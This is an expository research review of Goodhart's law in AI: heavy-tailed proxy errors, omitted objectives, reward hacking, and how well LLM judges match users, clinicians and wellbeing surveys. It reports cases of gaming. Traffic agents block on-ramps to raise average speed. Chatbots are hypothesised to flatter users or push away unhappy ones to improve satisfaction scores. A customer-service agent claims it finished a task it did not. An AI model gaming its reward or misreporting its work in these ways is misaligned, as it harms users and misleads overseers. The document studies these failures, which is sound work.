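Very large errors are extremely unlikely when errors follow a bell curve. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) worked out what happens when large errors are more common. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential as the value grows. Financial returns are a familiar example.

Suppose the score is the target plus an independent error. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the error's tail is heavy and the target's is sufficiently lighter, selecting for ever higher scores eventually brings the expected target back to its starting value. They call this "catastrophic" in their title, but it means only that optimisation gains nothing. If the error's tail is light enough and the target has no upper limit, the expected target instead grows without limit.

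In a crude example of the turn, the estimate is exactly right, except that one reply in a thousand contains a phrase that raises its estimate by between 10 and 1,000 points. The table gives the expected satisfaction of the chosen reply, in standard deviations above average.

| Replies to choose from | Normal error, correlation 0.6 | Exact estimate with rare large errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
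| 100 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 2.3 | about 0 |

With 100 replies, there is about a one in ten chance that any of them contains the phrase, and if none does, the user gets the best reply. With 10,000, the phrase almost certainly appears several times, and the reply with the biggest bonus is chosen, whatever its quality. A developer who checked this estimate on 200 replies would have an 82 percent chance of seeing perfect agreement.

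Developers usually try to contain such errors by penalising the model for moving too far from the original, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' outputs. Kwa and colleagues proved that this can fail if the errors have a heavy tail. A model could behave exactly as before, except that one reply in a million scores a million. Its average score would rise by about 1 and the divergence would stay small, but users would be no better served. The proof shows only that such a model exists, and the researchers concede that ordinary training would more likely produce a different one.

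*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) narrows the result further. For a broad class of rewards, including some heavy-tailed ones, best-of-n sampling can't produce runaway scores at almost no divergence. The divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of n, and the score grows no faster than a power of that logarithm. But this only limits how high the score goes, and best-of-n still selects the reply with the lucky phrase from among 10,000.

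Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of texts with two open reward models. The scores mostly had light tails, though one model's scores on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for strings that one of the models overrated. Using the most overrated string in 1 percent of replies would have raised the average score by a few hundredths of a point while greatly increasing divergence. Both models were small, and the search could not cover every possible text.

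### Errors that depend on quality

Researchers had already found that training with some reward models first improved answers and then made them worse, even though light-tailed errors should make this less likely. Kwa and colleagues think this most likely happens because error and quality are not independent.

An LLM judge might score very good and very bad conversations exactly but middling ones erratically. Even if its errors average zero at every level of quality and have light tails, when they are large enough, nearly all the highest scores go to middling conversations. Selecting more strictly by score then stops finding the good ones.

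El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed an example of the strong form by making large errors more likely where the goal is low, so that selecting on the proxy drove the goal to its minimum. Hours of use could fail this way as a proxy for wellbeing if the people with the longest hours were mostly those with nobody else to talk to. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, a lighter tail made the goal fall faster, the opposite of what the results for independent errors would suggest. So besides looking at the tail of the scores, a developer needs to know which users or replies are in it.

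Even bell curves can produce a turn if good and bad answers have different spreads. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers tasks with checkable answers. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, best-of-n sampling helps at first and later hurts. If correct answers lead by $d$ on average and the spread of wrong answers is larger by $s$, the highest wrong score catches up with the highest correct one when the number of samples is roughly

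$$n \approx e^{d^2/(2s^2)}$$

Suppose correct answers score one point higher on average and have a spread of 1. The crossover comes at about 3,000 samples if wrong answers have a spread of 1.25, but at about 7 if their spread is 1.5. The same arithmetic could apply to replies that satisfy users and replies that don't, and a developer with enough labelled conversations could estimate both spreads before optimising. The estimated crossover would be unreliable, since a small error in either spread moves it a long way and the formula is an approximation.

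### Leaving something out

A proxy can also be perfectly accurate about some of what people care about and omit the rest. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, use the example of a recommender system whose designer cares equally about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community wellbeing. Attention and screen space are limited, which they represent with a cap on the sum of squares:

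$$s_A^2 + s_B^2 + s_C^2 + s_D^2 \le 100$$

Wellbeing is very hard to measure, so the designer tells the system to maximise only revenue and engagement quality.

Suppose the service starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each and diversity and wellbeing at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources towards the proxy, the total rises to a peak of 20, when all four are at 5. The proxy is then 10 and can still rise, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the other two are at zero. The proxy has now reached its maximum of 14.1, and the total is also 14.1, lower than at the start.

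Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a general version. They assume that more of every attribute is better and that limited resources force trade-offs. They also assume that the proxy never changes and omits at least one attribute, and that the system eventually maximises it. The last assumption is that moving far enough in any direction is either impossible or undesirable, which tends to hold when each attribute has diminishing returns. Under these assumptions, overall utility ends up below any given level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

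The theorem only concerns where optimisation ends. The climb from 16 to 20 was a real gain, and a poorly designed product that is nowhere near its resource limits might improve on all four counts at once. The theorem doesn't predict when gains will turn into losses, and the designer can't tell from the proxy, which rises throughout.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also studied two remedies. If the system holds constant every attribute the proxy omits, gains in a suitably chosen proxy are real gains. Alternatively, the designer can keep updating the proxy to cover whatever people currently care about most. This guarantees improvement for a while, as long as the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly relative to the updates. A company can hardly hold wellbeing constant without measuring it, so both remedies need some information about the omitted attribute, even if only occasionally.

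### Proxies that cannot be hacked

Some researchers have asked for a proxy that is safe however hard a system optimises it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare policies, meaning rules for what a system does in each situation, possibly with some randomness. Write $J$ for a policy's expected reward. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

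$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

so that moving from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ raises the proxy and lowers the real thing.

A proxy can rank individual behaviours correctly and still misrank chatbots that mix them. Suppose frank advice is worth 3 to a user, a bland reply 2 and flattery 0, and a proxy scores them 3, 1 and 0, which is the correct order. A chatbot that gives frank advice half the time and flattery the other half averages 1.5 on the proxy, ahead of a chatbot that is always bland, which scores 1. But the mixed chatbot is worth an average of 1.5 to the user, and the bland one is worth 2. To rank every such mixture correctly, the proxy must also get the relative gaps between behaviours right, which scores learned from comparisons may not do.

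Skalse and colleagues proved that when a system can choose from all randomised policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. The same is true when the choice is restricted to policies that already do well.

There are useful exceptions when the set of policies is finite. Suppose cleaning each of three rooms is equally valuable, and a robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Rewarding it for only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. Rewarding it for the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning both other rooms. Skalse and colleagues proved that a finite set of policies always allows some unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward, though *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) has since added a technical condition that the proof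 needs. A team using an estimate to choose between five finished chatbots is therefore in a better position than one using it to train a chatbot, but it still has to find out whether the estimate ranks those five correctly.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also considers systems that have the right reward but wrong beliefs about what their actions lead to. These systems can also prefer the worse of two policies, and here even limiting the choice to a finite set of policies doesn't guarantee an exception. A chatbot trying to improve its users' life satisfaction in six months would need accurate predictions about those six months as well as a good measure of life satisfaction. The paper derives a planning horizon within which the ranking mistakes stay below a chosen size.

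Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict, because a proxy counts as hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the wrong order. This holds even if the difference between them is tiny or no training run would reach the worse one. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also points out that a proxy can be hackable whether the policy a system actually adopts is good, bad or disastrous.

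### Staying close to familiar behaviour

A reward model with a low average error can still lead to bad choices when a system searches widely for high-scoring replies. For example, a model might score 9,999 of every 10,000 replies exactly and overrate the last by ten points, enough to give it the highest score. The average error is only a thousandth of a point, but a system that can produce any reply and maximises the score will always produce the overrated one. If that is the worst reply, the regret (the shortfall from the best reply available) is as large as it can be. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) therefore analyses best-of-n sampling with an adjustable measure of error. At one end of its range, the measure is the average squared error, and at the other it depends only on the largest error.

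Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define a proxy as a measure that correlates with the true reward across the behaviour of some base policy, such as the chatbot before training on the proxy. Ordinary testing can confirm that correlation without showing that the proxy is safe to optimise. They define reward hacking as optimising the proxy and ending up with less true reward than the base policy. In a traffic simulation, average speed correlated with short commutes as long as cars drove as people do. When the researchers trained self-driving cars to raise average speed, the cars blocked the motorway's on-ramps, which kept traffic on the motorway flowing freely but left the drivers behind them stuck on the ramps.

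Laidlaw and colleagues proved a lower limit on what happens to the target. If $r$ is the correlation under the base policy and all gains are in standard deviations,

$$\text{target gain} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the base policy's. It punishes behaviour that used to be rare much more heavily than the KL divergence does.

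The best-of-100 example shows how conservative this guarantee is. For best-of-n sampling, $\chi^2$ equals $n^2/(2n-1) - 1$, or about 49 when n is 100. With a correlation of 0.6 and a proxy gain of 2.5, the formula guarantees only that satisfaction falls by no more than 5.2 standard deviations. If the errors follow a bell curve, satisfaction rises by 1.5 standard deviations, so the result depends heavily on how the errors are distributed.

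The guarantee is useful when optimisation is mild. If the estimate's scores follow a bell curve, picking the best of three replies raises satisfaction by at least 0.2 standard deviations, whatever form the errors take. The guaranteed gain stays positive up to the best of seven. If the correlation is only 0.3, even picking the best of three has no guaranteed gain.

To use the formula, a developer needs to know $r$, the measure's correlation with the target itself. If the target is wellbeing, the measure's correlation with star ratings can't be used instead. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) addresses part of this uncertainty by training a system against every proxy that is sufficiently correlated with the true reward, so the developer doesn't need to know which one is right. The developer still has to assume how strong that correlation is.

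In conversations that run for months, the usual penalty can miss large cumulative changes because it compares the new model's choices with the old model's one step at a time. In a simulation of diabetes care, Laidlaw and colleagues found that a policy giving slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy by this measure, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. They recommend penalising changes in the situations a system brings about as well as in its individual actions. The two penalties are equivalent for a single reply. Over many replies, a companion chatbot that flatters a little more in every message could incur only a small penalty at each step and still leave its user in a quite different situation after a year.

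### Very capable systems and long-term outcomes

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) analyses the limiting case, in which a system knows how its environment works and picks the best possible policy for a fixed proxy. The proxy scores outcomes regardless of how the system achieves them. Under the paper's conditions, optimising almost any such proxy leads to catastrophe, defined as falling below a safety threshold set no higher than what an untrained system would achieve. Avoiding this would take more information about the designer's preferences than anyone could practically supply.

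In this model, incompetent systems are harmless. A coding agent that makes random changes to an energy grid's software won't get them accepted, but one that is very good at minimising recorded outages might do so in a way that nobody wants. Marklund and colleagues also proved that limiting a system's capability by the right amount makes its results both safe and valuable. Their argument covers reward models trained on human choices, but it assumes that the objective stays fixed, whereas Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend revising it along the way.

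The result bears on proposals to train chatbots for long-term wellbeing. Replacing a thumbs-up with a life satisfaction survey six months later would reduce the horizon error. It would also reward the chatbot for an outcome six months away without restricting how it achieves that outcome. A capable enough system might learn to lower people's expectations, or to get unhappy users to leave before they are surveyed. A developer can avoid some of this by training on something else and keeping the survey as a check, though the check becomes less reliable once the developer starts choosing versions by their survey results.

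## Tests against users' own ratings

The most direct way to check a satisfaction estimate is to compare it with ratings from the people who had the conversations, but few researchers do this. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 31 recent conference papers on personalised language models. All 31 tested systems on stored or simulated data, and only two also included studies with real end users. Researchers more often compare LLM judges with outside annotators who read the transcripts. The judges do much better on that test, but it doesn't measure how well they match the users' own ratings.

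### Predicting what a user will say

Wang and colleagues' evaluator builds a memory of each user's past ratings. They tested it on 90 users and 6,474 replies, and the table compares it with simpler methods. F1 combines the share of unsatisfying replies that a method catches with the share of its warnings that are right. A perfect method scores 1.

| Method | Correlation with users' ratings | F1 for dissatisfied replies |
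|---|---|---|
| Five generic LLM judges | 0.13 to 0.21 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
| Reusing the user's score for a similar past reply | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Judge with a memory of the user | 0.36 | 0.37 |

A judge's scores account for about 4 percent of the variation in users' ratings when the correlation is 0.2, and about 13 percent when it is 0.36.

Reusing an old score, without judging the new reply, correlates with users' ratings nearly as well as the full evaluator does. Much of the memory's benefit probably comes from showing which users rate generously and which rate strictly. That helps predict ratings but doesn't help a developer choose between two replies to the same person. The evaluator's better F1 suggests that it also gets useful information from the reply itself.

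These correlations are low for an estimate that somebody wants to optimise. If scores follow a bell curve, the guarantee that Laidlaw and colleagues proved ensures an average gain of only 0.07 standard deviations from picking whichever of two replies has the higher estimate, at a correlation of 0.36. At a correlation of 0.2, it ensures no gain. The real gain could well be larger. If the errors also follow a bell curve, it would be about 0.2 standard deviations at a correlation of 0.36.

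The figures in the table might differ for other people, because the users were mostly students. Better models might also raise them. Every LLM method in the table used Qwen3-8B, a small model, and with GPT-5.4-mini the memory-based evaluator reached 0.42 on a subset of 20 users. Training may help too. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes models trained to play the part of a user and rate each reply. In 909 real conversations about maths problems and document writing, their average ratings followed users' own ratings more closely than those of models that were only prompted to do so.

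Balepur and colleagues gave LLM judges a harder task. They had built a deep-research tool that searches scientific papers and writes a long report with citations. It infers a profile of the user from papers the user picks, then proposes ways to tailor the report, such as adding a section on a method the user favours. The tool did well in tests with simulated users and LLM judges. The researchers then watched 21 computer scientists use it in 90-minute interviews and collected 1,044 judgements of its profiles, proposals and reports.

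The participants liked 73 percent of what they saw. Their complaints about the rest included nine common faults that the earlier tests had missed. Some profiles generalized a feature of one paper to all the researcher's work. Many of the rejected proposals would have narrowed the report too much, and many of the disappointing report passages were too vague to be useful. Other faults would be very hard to detect without asking the participants, such as a profile statement that was accurate but unimportant.

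Four LLM judges tried to predict these reactions, and none did significantly better than the majority-class baseline, which is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. For each kind of fault, the researchers matched each output a user had disliked with two the same user had liked, one chosen at random and one as similar in style as possible. Two thirds of the outputs were therefore liked, so always answering "liked" would be right 67 percent of the time. The judges received the same context as the users, along with a definition of the fault and six examples. Every user contributed liked and disliked outputs in the same proportion, so the judges couldn't improve their accuracy by working out which users were more generous.

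Balepur and colleagues deliberately made this test difficult by using similar-looking liked outputs. Changing the number of examples made little difference, but they concede that another prompt, or a reward model trained on more data, might succeed. They also point out that users' ratings are imperfect. Participants had to guess whether a report would save them time later, so their ratings may contain the horizon error.

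### Judging a stranger's conversation

Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique (2026), in *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, report a much more favourable result for LLM judges. They gave simulated customers different personalities and had them book hotels and restaurants through an AI assistant. Two LLM judges compared pairs of these conversations and chose the one the customer would find more satisfying. Two human annotators also judged 175 of the pairs. On average, the judges agreed with the annotators in 59.0 percent of ratings, while the annotators agreed with each other in 47.4 percent. Annotators often called a tie, which the judges rarely did. With ties excluded, the figures rise to 76.3 and 65.1 percent.

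A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, even if it has no information about the customer that they lack. Suppose that, on a question with two possible answers, each annotator independently gives the more common answer 80 percent of the time. Two annotators then agree 68 percent of the time ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2$). A judge that always gives the more common answer agrees with each of them 80 percent of the time, because its answers are less noisy than a single annotator's.

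The customers in this study were language models, so there were no real customers to ask whether they were satisfied. Shoaeinaeini and colleagues call their measure "an observer judgment of presumed satisfaction". The study shows that LLM judges can predict how satisfied observers will presume a customer to be.

A person rating their own conversation knows things an observer doesn't, such as what they wanted but didn't mention, what they had already tried, and sometimes whether the advice worked. Suppose a user asks for a quick dinner recipe and gets a well-written one for something they cooked yesterday. The user rates it 2, but two people reading the transcript and an LLM judge would probably all rate it 4. The three would agree perfectly and still misjudge how satisfied the user was.

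*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured this gap for emotions. In the study, 123 American social media users submitted 729 of their own posts and marked the emotions in each, from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Six strangers and five LLMs then labelled the same posts. Against the users' own labels, strangers who differed from the user in at least two of age, sex and race had an average F1 of 0.28, strangers who matched on all three had 0.32, and the LLMs had 0.40. The LLMs did better mainly because they found more of the emotions that users had marked. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion.

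Posts written for an audience differ from chats with an assistant, the list of emotions was unusually detailed, and the LLMs are now old. But the study shows that an LLM can beat human readers and still identify the writer's feelings poorly. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024) found a smaller gap when it took people's own answers to questions as the truth. In the cases with the most confident predictions, GPT-4 was right 79.2 percent of the time, compared with 71.4 percent for outside human judges.

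Developers still commonly validate LLM judges against strangers' ratings. *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026) reports that its judge agreed with the majority of annotators in 90.1 percent of cases. The annotators were nine computer science graduate students who read a user's profile and chose the reply that seemed more personalised and useful, but the users themselves might have chosen differently.

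### Satisfaction and success in GAUGE

Even a perfect estimate of satisfaction may not show whether users got what they needed. In *GAUGE*, a customer-service study by Bodhwani and colleagues, three annotators rated satisfaction in 150 conversations on a scale from 1 to 7. Judges built on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 closely reproduced these ratings, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.83. But the ratings did not show whether the agents had done what the simulated customers asked.

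| Annotators' rating | Task failed | Task succeeded | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied (5 or higher) | 23 | 17 | 57.5% |
| Not satisfied | 63 | 47 | 57.3% |
| All conversations | 86 | 64 | 57.3% |

Of the conversations that users rated as satisfying, 57.5 percent had failed, compared with 57.3 percent of all conversations. A high rating was therefore almost no help in predicting whether a conversation had failed.

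This comparison depends on where the line between satisfied and dissatisfied falls, whereas AUC (area under the curve) uses the whole rating scale. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Suppose two successful conversations have ratings of 6 and 3, and two failed ones have 5 and 2. The success has the higher rating in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Ratings unrelated to success would give 0.5. The annotators' ratings had a slightly lower AUC of 0.44, though with 150 conversations the difference could be chance.

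A failure can look like good service. In one conversation, a customer asked an agent to change all his pending T-shirt orders to a small, purple V-neck. The agent said it had done so, and annotators rated the conversation 5.5 out of 7 on average. But one order had not changed, and nothing in the visible conversation showed this.

Bodhwani and colleagues then compared two kinds of LLM judge on about 3,700 conversations, of which 40.2 percent had failed. One judge saw only the visible messages and rated how the conversation would feel to an ordinary shopper. Of the conversations it rated as satisfying, 32.7 percent had failed, and its AUC was 0.49. The other judge also saw the customer's goal and the agent's actions in the company's systems, and was instructed to check whether the agent had followed policy and resolved the task. Of the conversations it accepted, 20.0 percent had failed, and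 its AUC was 0.73. The researchers attributed the improvement to the extra evidence, but the two judges also had different instructions, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

The 150 conversations don't show that satisfaction is always uninformative. Only 40 had high ratings, so the 57.5 percent has a margin of error of about 15 points. Annotators were told to rate how it felt to be served and warned that an agent can feel great without solving the problem, which makes a weak link between ratings and success less surprising. The sample also included agents that the researchers had deliberately crippled. One had to stop after a few steps and never completed a task, but its conversations still had an average rating of 4.6 out of 7.

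Base rates also make some of the study's other results less worrying. When the researchers replaced the simulated customer with a harsher one, 69.8 percent of the conversations that the feelings-only judge rated satisfying had failed. This is higher than the 57.5 percent figure but lower than the failure rate for all conversations in that run, which was roughly 79 percent, so a high rating was a mildly good sign.

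The study's maths tutoring sessions are better evidence about real users because the people who rated them had taken part. In one session, the problem was how many passes 11 players make if each passes to every other player three times. The tutor correctly worked out that one player makes 30 passes but gave the total as 165 instead of 330, and the user rated the session 10 out of 10. Of the 31 sessions rated 8 or higher, 12 (38.7 percent) contained a wrong answer. Bodhwani and colleagues compare that rate with a fixed ceiling of 20 percent rather than with the failure rate of all the sessions, so the result shows that happy users are often misinformed, but not whether this happens more or less often than with unhappy users.

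### Ranking agents and deciding when to trust the ranking

Companies often want to know which of several agents is best. Errors in individual conversations matter less for this purpose, because averaging over many conversations removes much of the noise. *GAUGE* covered 25 versions of agents, built on 13 models, with an average of about 150 conversations each. The agents' verified success rates ranged from 28 to 87 percent. The ranking by the judge that saw the agents' actions had a correlation of 0.94 with the ranking by verified success.

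Most of that agreement comes from easy comparisons. Among pairs of agents whose success rates differed by at least 10 percentage points, the judge picked the worse agent less than 1 percent of the time. Among the 87 closer pairs, it did so 27 times, or 31 percent (95 percent interval, 12 to 50 percent). The verified success rates have a standard error of three or four points for most agents, so in some of the close pairs the judge may have picked the agent that was really better.

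Averaging the scores of four judges did not help, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. The average also got 27 of the 87 close pairs wrong. Declining to choose when the difference in scores was small enough to be noise cut the error rate to 14.8 percent on the close pairs that were still ranked, which were fewer than half. The known bias of LLM judges towards their own models also appeared. Compared with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 rated agents built on Claude about 0.75 points higher on the seven-point scale than its ratings of other agents would predict. This did not change the overall ranking but could push an agent past a pass mark.

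Bodhwani and colleagues recommend a routine they call "calibrate-then-trust". A team first runs the expensive check of real outcomes on a representative set of tasks, to learn which differences between agents the cheap judge can detect. It then uses the judge for everyday decisions within those limits. The team repeats the check when it changes the judge or the simulated customer, when it starts testing a different range of agents, or when the leading candidates are nearly equal. The researchers prefer these triggers to a fixed schedule.

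Despite its name, the routine leaves the judge's scores uncorrected. The researchers tried correcting them by weighting types of customer differently. This raised the correlation with success from 0.71 to 0.80 on the data used to set the weights, but the correlation was only 0.68 on types of customer left out of that data.

A team can also check automatically, at no cost, whether each conversation reached its end. This catches agents that stop halfway, but such stops accounted for only 3.5 percent of failures among the 25 agents. In the rest, the agent finished normally but did the wrong thing.

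The routine needs an outcome that software can verify, and the use of simulated customers limits how far the results apply to real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes a study in which 451 people played the customer in 165 tasks from an earlier version of the same benchmark. Customers simulated by 31 language models were too cooperative, showed little realistic frustration and gave more uniformly positive feedback than the people did. Agents also succeeded more often with simulated customers than with people. Bodhwani and colleagues simulated impatient, distracted and suspicious customers as well as polite ones, which may reduce the problem. Their ranking barely changed when they used a different model to play the customers.

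The same comparison with real people showed that rule-based checks of success miss much of what users care about. A customer might get the right refund and still resent having to ask five times. Bodhwani and colleagues accept that satisfaction is part of the experience and recommend that companies measure it alongside success.

### Checking mental health graders against clinicians

No database shows whether a chatbot's conversation with someone in distress went well. Developers of mental health benchmarks usually simulate users, have an LLM grade the chatbot's replies, and check those grades against clinicians' judgments.

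In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) compared LLM judges with clinicians on VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to users who may be suicidal. Six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians rating each one. They used five criteria, including whether the chatbot noticed signs of risk, asked directly about them and guided the user to human help. The clinicians' agreement with each other was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance. Four LLM judges scored between 0.77 and 0.82 for agreement with the clinicians' consensus.

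In a safety test, the number of dangerous responses the judges miss matters more than their overall agreement with the clinicians. The judges missed between 15 and 23 percent of the cases in which the clinicians saw a high potential for harm. The simulated users were another weakness. The researchers had told some to be open about suicidal thoughts and others to be guarded, but the clinicians' view of how open a user was matched the instructions only 36.5 percent of the time. Guarded users are the hardest for a chatbot to recognise, so a benchmark that doesn't portray them reliably could make chatbots look safer than they are.

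Clinicians don't always agree well enough to provide a standard. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses on eight factors. Their reliability, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was between 0.09 and 0.30, well below the 0.40 that researchers usually treat as the minimum. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. The disagreements were consistent, with average gaps between raters of up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, one psychiatrist put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third stressed cultural context. A grader trained on their average ratings would follow an approach that none of them takes.

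The difference between the two studies probably comes partly from what the clinicians judged. The VERA-MH form breaks each rating into specific items, such as whether the chatbot gave a crisis line. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, which developed the test, and trained on the form together. Jafari and colleagues also gave their psychiatrists shared instructions, but asked for broader judgements of quality and safety. Clinicians can agree more easily on specific items, but they can agree that a chatbot gave a crisis line and still disagree about whether giving it at that moment helped.

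Other benchmarks use similar checks:

- *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable patterns in chatbots' behaviour, compared its judge with six human annotators. The judge agreed with them in 86.7 percent of cases, and they agreed with each other in 88.9 percent.
- Sword Health (2025), a healthcare company, checked whether the judge in its MindEval benchmark ranked simulated therapy sessions as psychologists did. The correlations were moderate to high, and within the range of the psychologists' agreement with each other.
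- Stade (2026) describes a test for users with psychosis, with seven criteria informed by clinicians and a set of human consensus labels. It compares a single LLM judge with a majority vote of several.

How well a grader works also depends on the quality it is grading. Badawi (2026) reports that LLM judges consistently gave higher scores than human experts. The judges were reliable on how informative a response was and how well it guided the user, less precise on empathy, and sometimes unreliable on safety. A single agreement figure could hide these differences.

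Transluce, an AI research organisation, ran the largest of these projects and also tried to make the simulated users more realistic. In August 2026 it published an evaluation of 77 versions of AI models in more than 50,000 simulated conversations. More than 30 clinical experts helped define and validate the 14 behaviours that its judges look for, and human labellers checked the judges. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised information about how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about their mental health, which Transluce used to design and check the simulated users. Transluce counts only half of the 14 behaviours as clinically validated, with a well understood effect on people in crisis. The others are more exploratory, such as helping with a story about suicide that may be about the user.

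All these checks assess how a chatbot behaves, but a chatbot can follow good practice without the user getting better. *Responsible Evaluation of AI for Mental Health* (2026) points out that clinicians and users judge success by changes in symptoms, daily functioning and safety over time. Simulated users have no symptoms to track, so a benchmark built on them can't show whether its scores predict those changes.

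## Tests against surveys of life satisfaction

Only the person living a life can report how satisfying it is, and large surveys have asked people about this for decades. Researchers can therefore compare AI estimates of life satisfaction with tens of thousands of people's own answers. How well LLMs do depends on whether researchers compare individual answers, patterns across groups or choices between whole lives. Errors in the survey answers also limit how closely any estimate can match them.

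### Sixty-four countries

*Simulating human well-being with large language models* (2025) is the final version of the 64-country study by Pataranutaporn and colleagues. The researchers took 1,000 people per country from the 2017–2022 wave of the World Values Survey, fitted a regression to 80 percent of the sample and tested it on the rest. The regression's predictions missed people's answers by 1.37 points on average, compared with 1.57 for GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 and 1.80 for Gemma 3, the worst of the four LLMs. For scale, the researchers note that a major life event such as unemployment or marriage has an effect of roughly 0.4 points.

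Part of the gap may come from the survey using a scale from 1 to 10 while the prompt asked the LLMs for a score from 0 to 10. A 7 on the survey's scale is equivalent to about 6.7 on the LLMs' scale, so an LLM that judged someone's satisfaction perfectly would still have been slightly off.

All the methods were least accurate for people who rated their lives at 4 or below, most accurate for those between 6 and 8, and somewhat less accurate for those at the very top. Any method that mostly guesses near the middle will show this pattern, but it was stronger for the LLMs. A government that used LLMs to find people in need of help would get its least accurate estimates for those people.

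Pataranutaporn and colleagues ran the same regression on the LLMs' predictions and on the real answers, then compared the weights to see where the LLMs went wrong. The LLMs gave too little weight to income and to how much freedom people felt they had. They exaggerated the harm from unemployment and poor health, and overrated the importance people place on democracy. Three of the four LLMs also predicted a strong benefit from education, which was only weakly linked to life satisfaction in the survey.

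The regression had an advantage because it was fitted to about 51,000 people's answers, while the LLMs were given none. The comparison is still the right one for a government that already runs a survey, since fitting a regression costs almost nothing. LLMs would be most useful to governments that have no survey and so can't fit a regression, provided the LLMs were accurate about countries with little data.

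The LLMs were least accurate about those countries. After accounting for characteristics such as income, health and employment, countries ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 above it in people's real answers. The LLMs' predictions mostly put them within half a point of the United States, and Llama's within 0.2. Mexicans, Colombians and Peruvians are unusually satisfied given their circumstances, but the LLMs predicted ordinary or slightly low scores for them. Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe had the lowest adjusted scores, but the LLMs put them only a little below average. With 1,000 people per country, random errors in individual predictions should average out to less than a tenth of a point, so errors this large must run in the same direction for most people in a country.

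Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest two causes. One is that the LLMs learned mostly from text about rich, well-connected countries. Errors were larger where incomes, development and internet use were lower. The LLMs also predicted about the same benefit from extra income everywhere, but in the survey the benefit was larger in less developed countries. This evidence is only suggestive, because poor countries differ from rich ones in many ways besides how much text they produce.

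The other cause is that LLMs treat similar wording as a sign of similar effects. The researchers' experiment with invented characteristics, including dinosaur companions, supported this explanation for three of the four models.

The researchers then tried to correct the predictions by telling Claude 3.5 Haiku that people in Sub-Saharan Africa tend to be less satisfied with their lives than people in most of the world. They had it predict again for 14,000 people in 14 countries. Claude had originally put people in Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe level with similar Americans or above them. With the added sentence, its estimates for all four countries were clearly lower, but still too high. Its predictions also changed for countries that the sentence didn't mention, including some in Latin America. The correction also relied on a fact learned by surveying the region, and LLM estimates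 were supposed to avoid the expense of such surveys.

The published paper concludes that LLMs should not replace people's own reports of their wellbeing.

### Newer models

In September 2026 Powdthavee, who co-wrote the study, ran a related test on six newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, 2026) used profiles of 93,901 people from 66 countries and territories in the same survey wave, this time with the correct scale. Within income groups, people's answers had an average standard deviation of 2.17 points. The models' predictions had standard deviations of 0.86 to 1.64 points, which is 24 to 60 percent smaller than in the survey answers.

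Some narrowing is unavoidable, and Powdthavee found it in ordinary regression too. If $r$ is the correlation between a method's predictions and people's answers, the predictions with the smallest average squared error have a spread of only

$$SD_{\text{predictions}} = r \times SD_{\text{answers}}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the best predictions vary half as much as the answers do. The prompt also asked for the answer each person would most likely give, which discourages extreme guesses.

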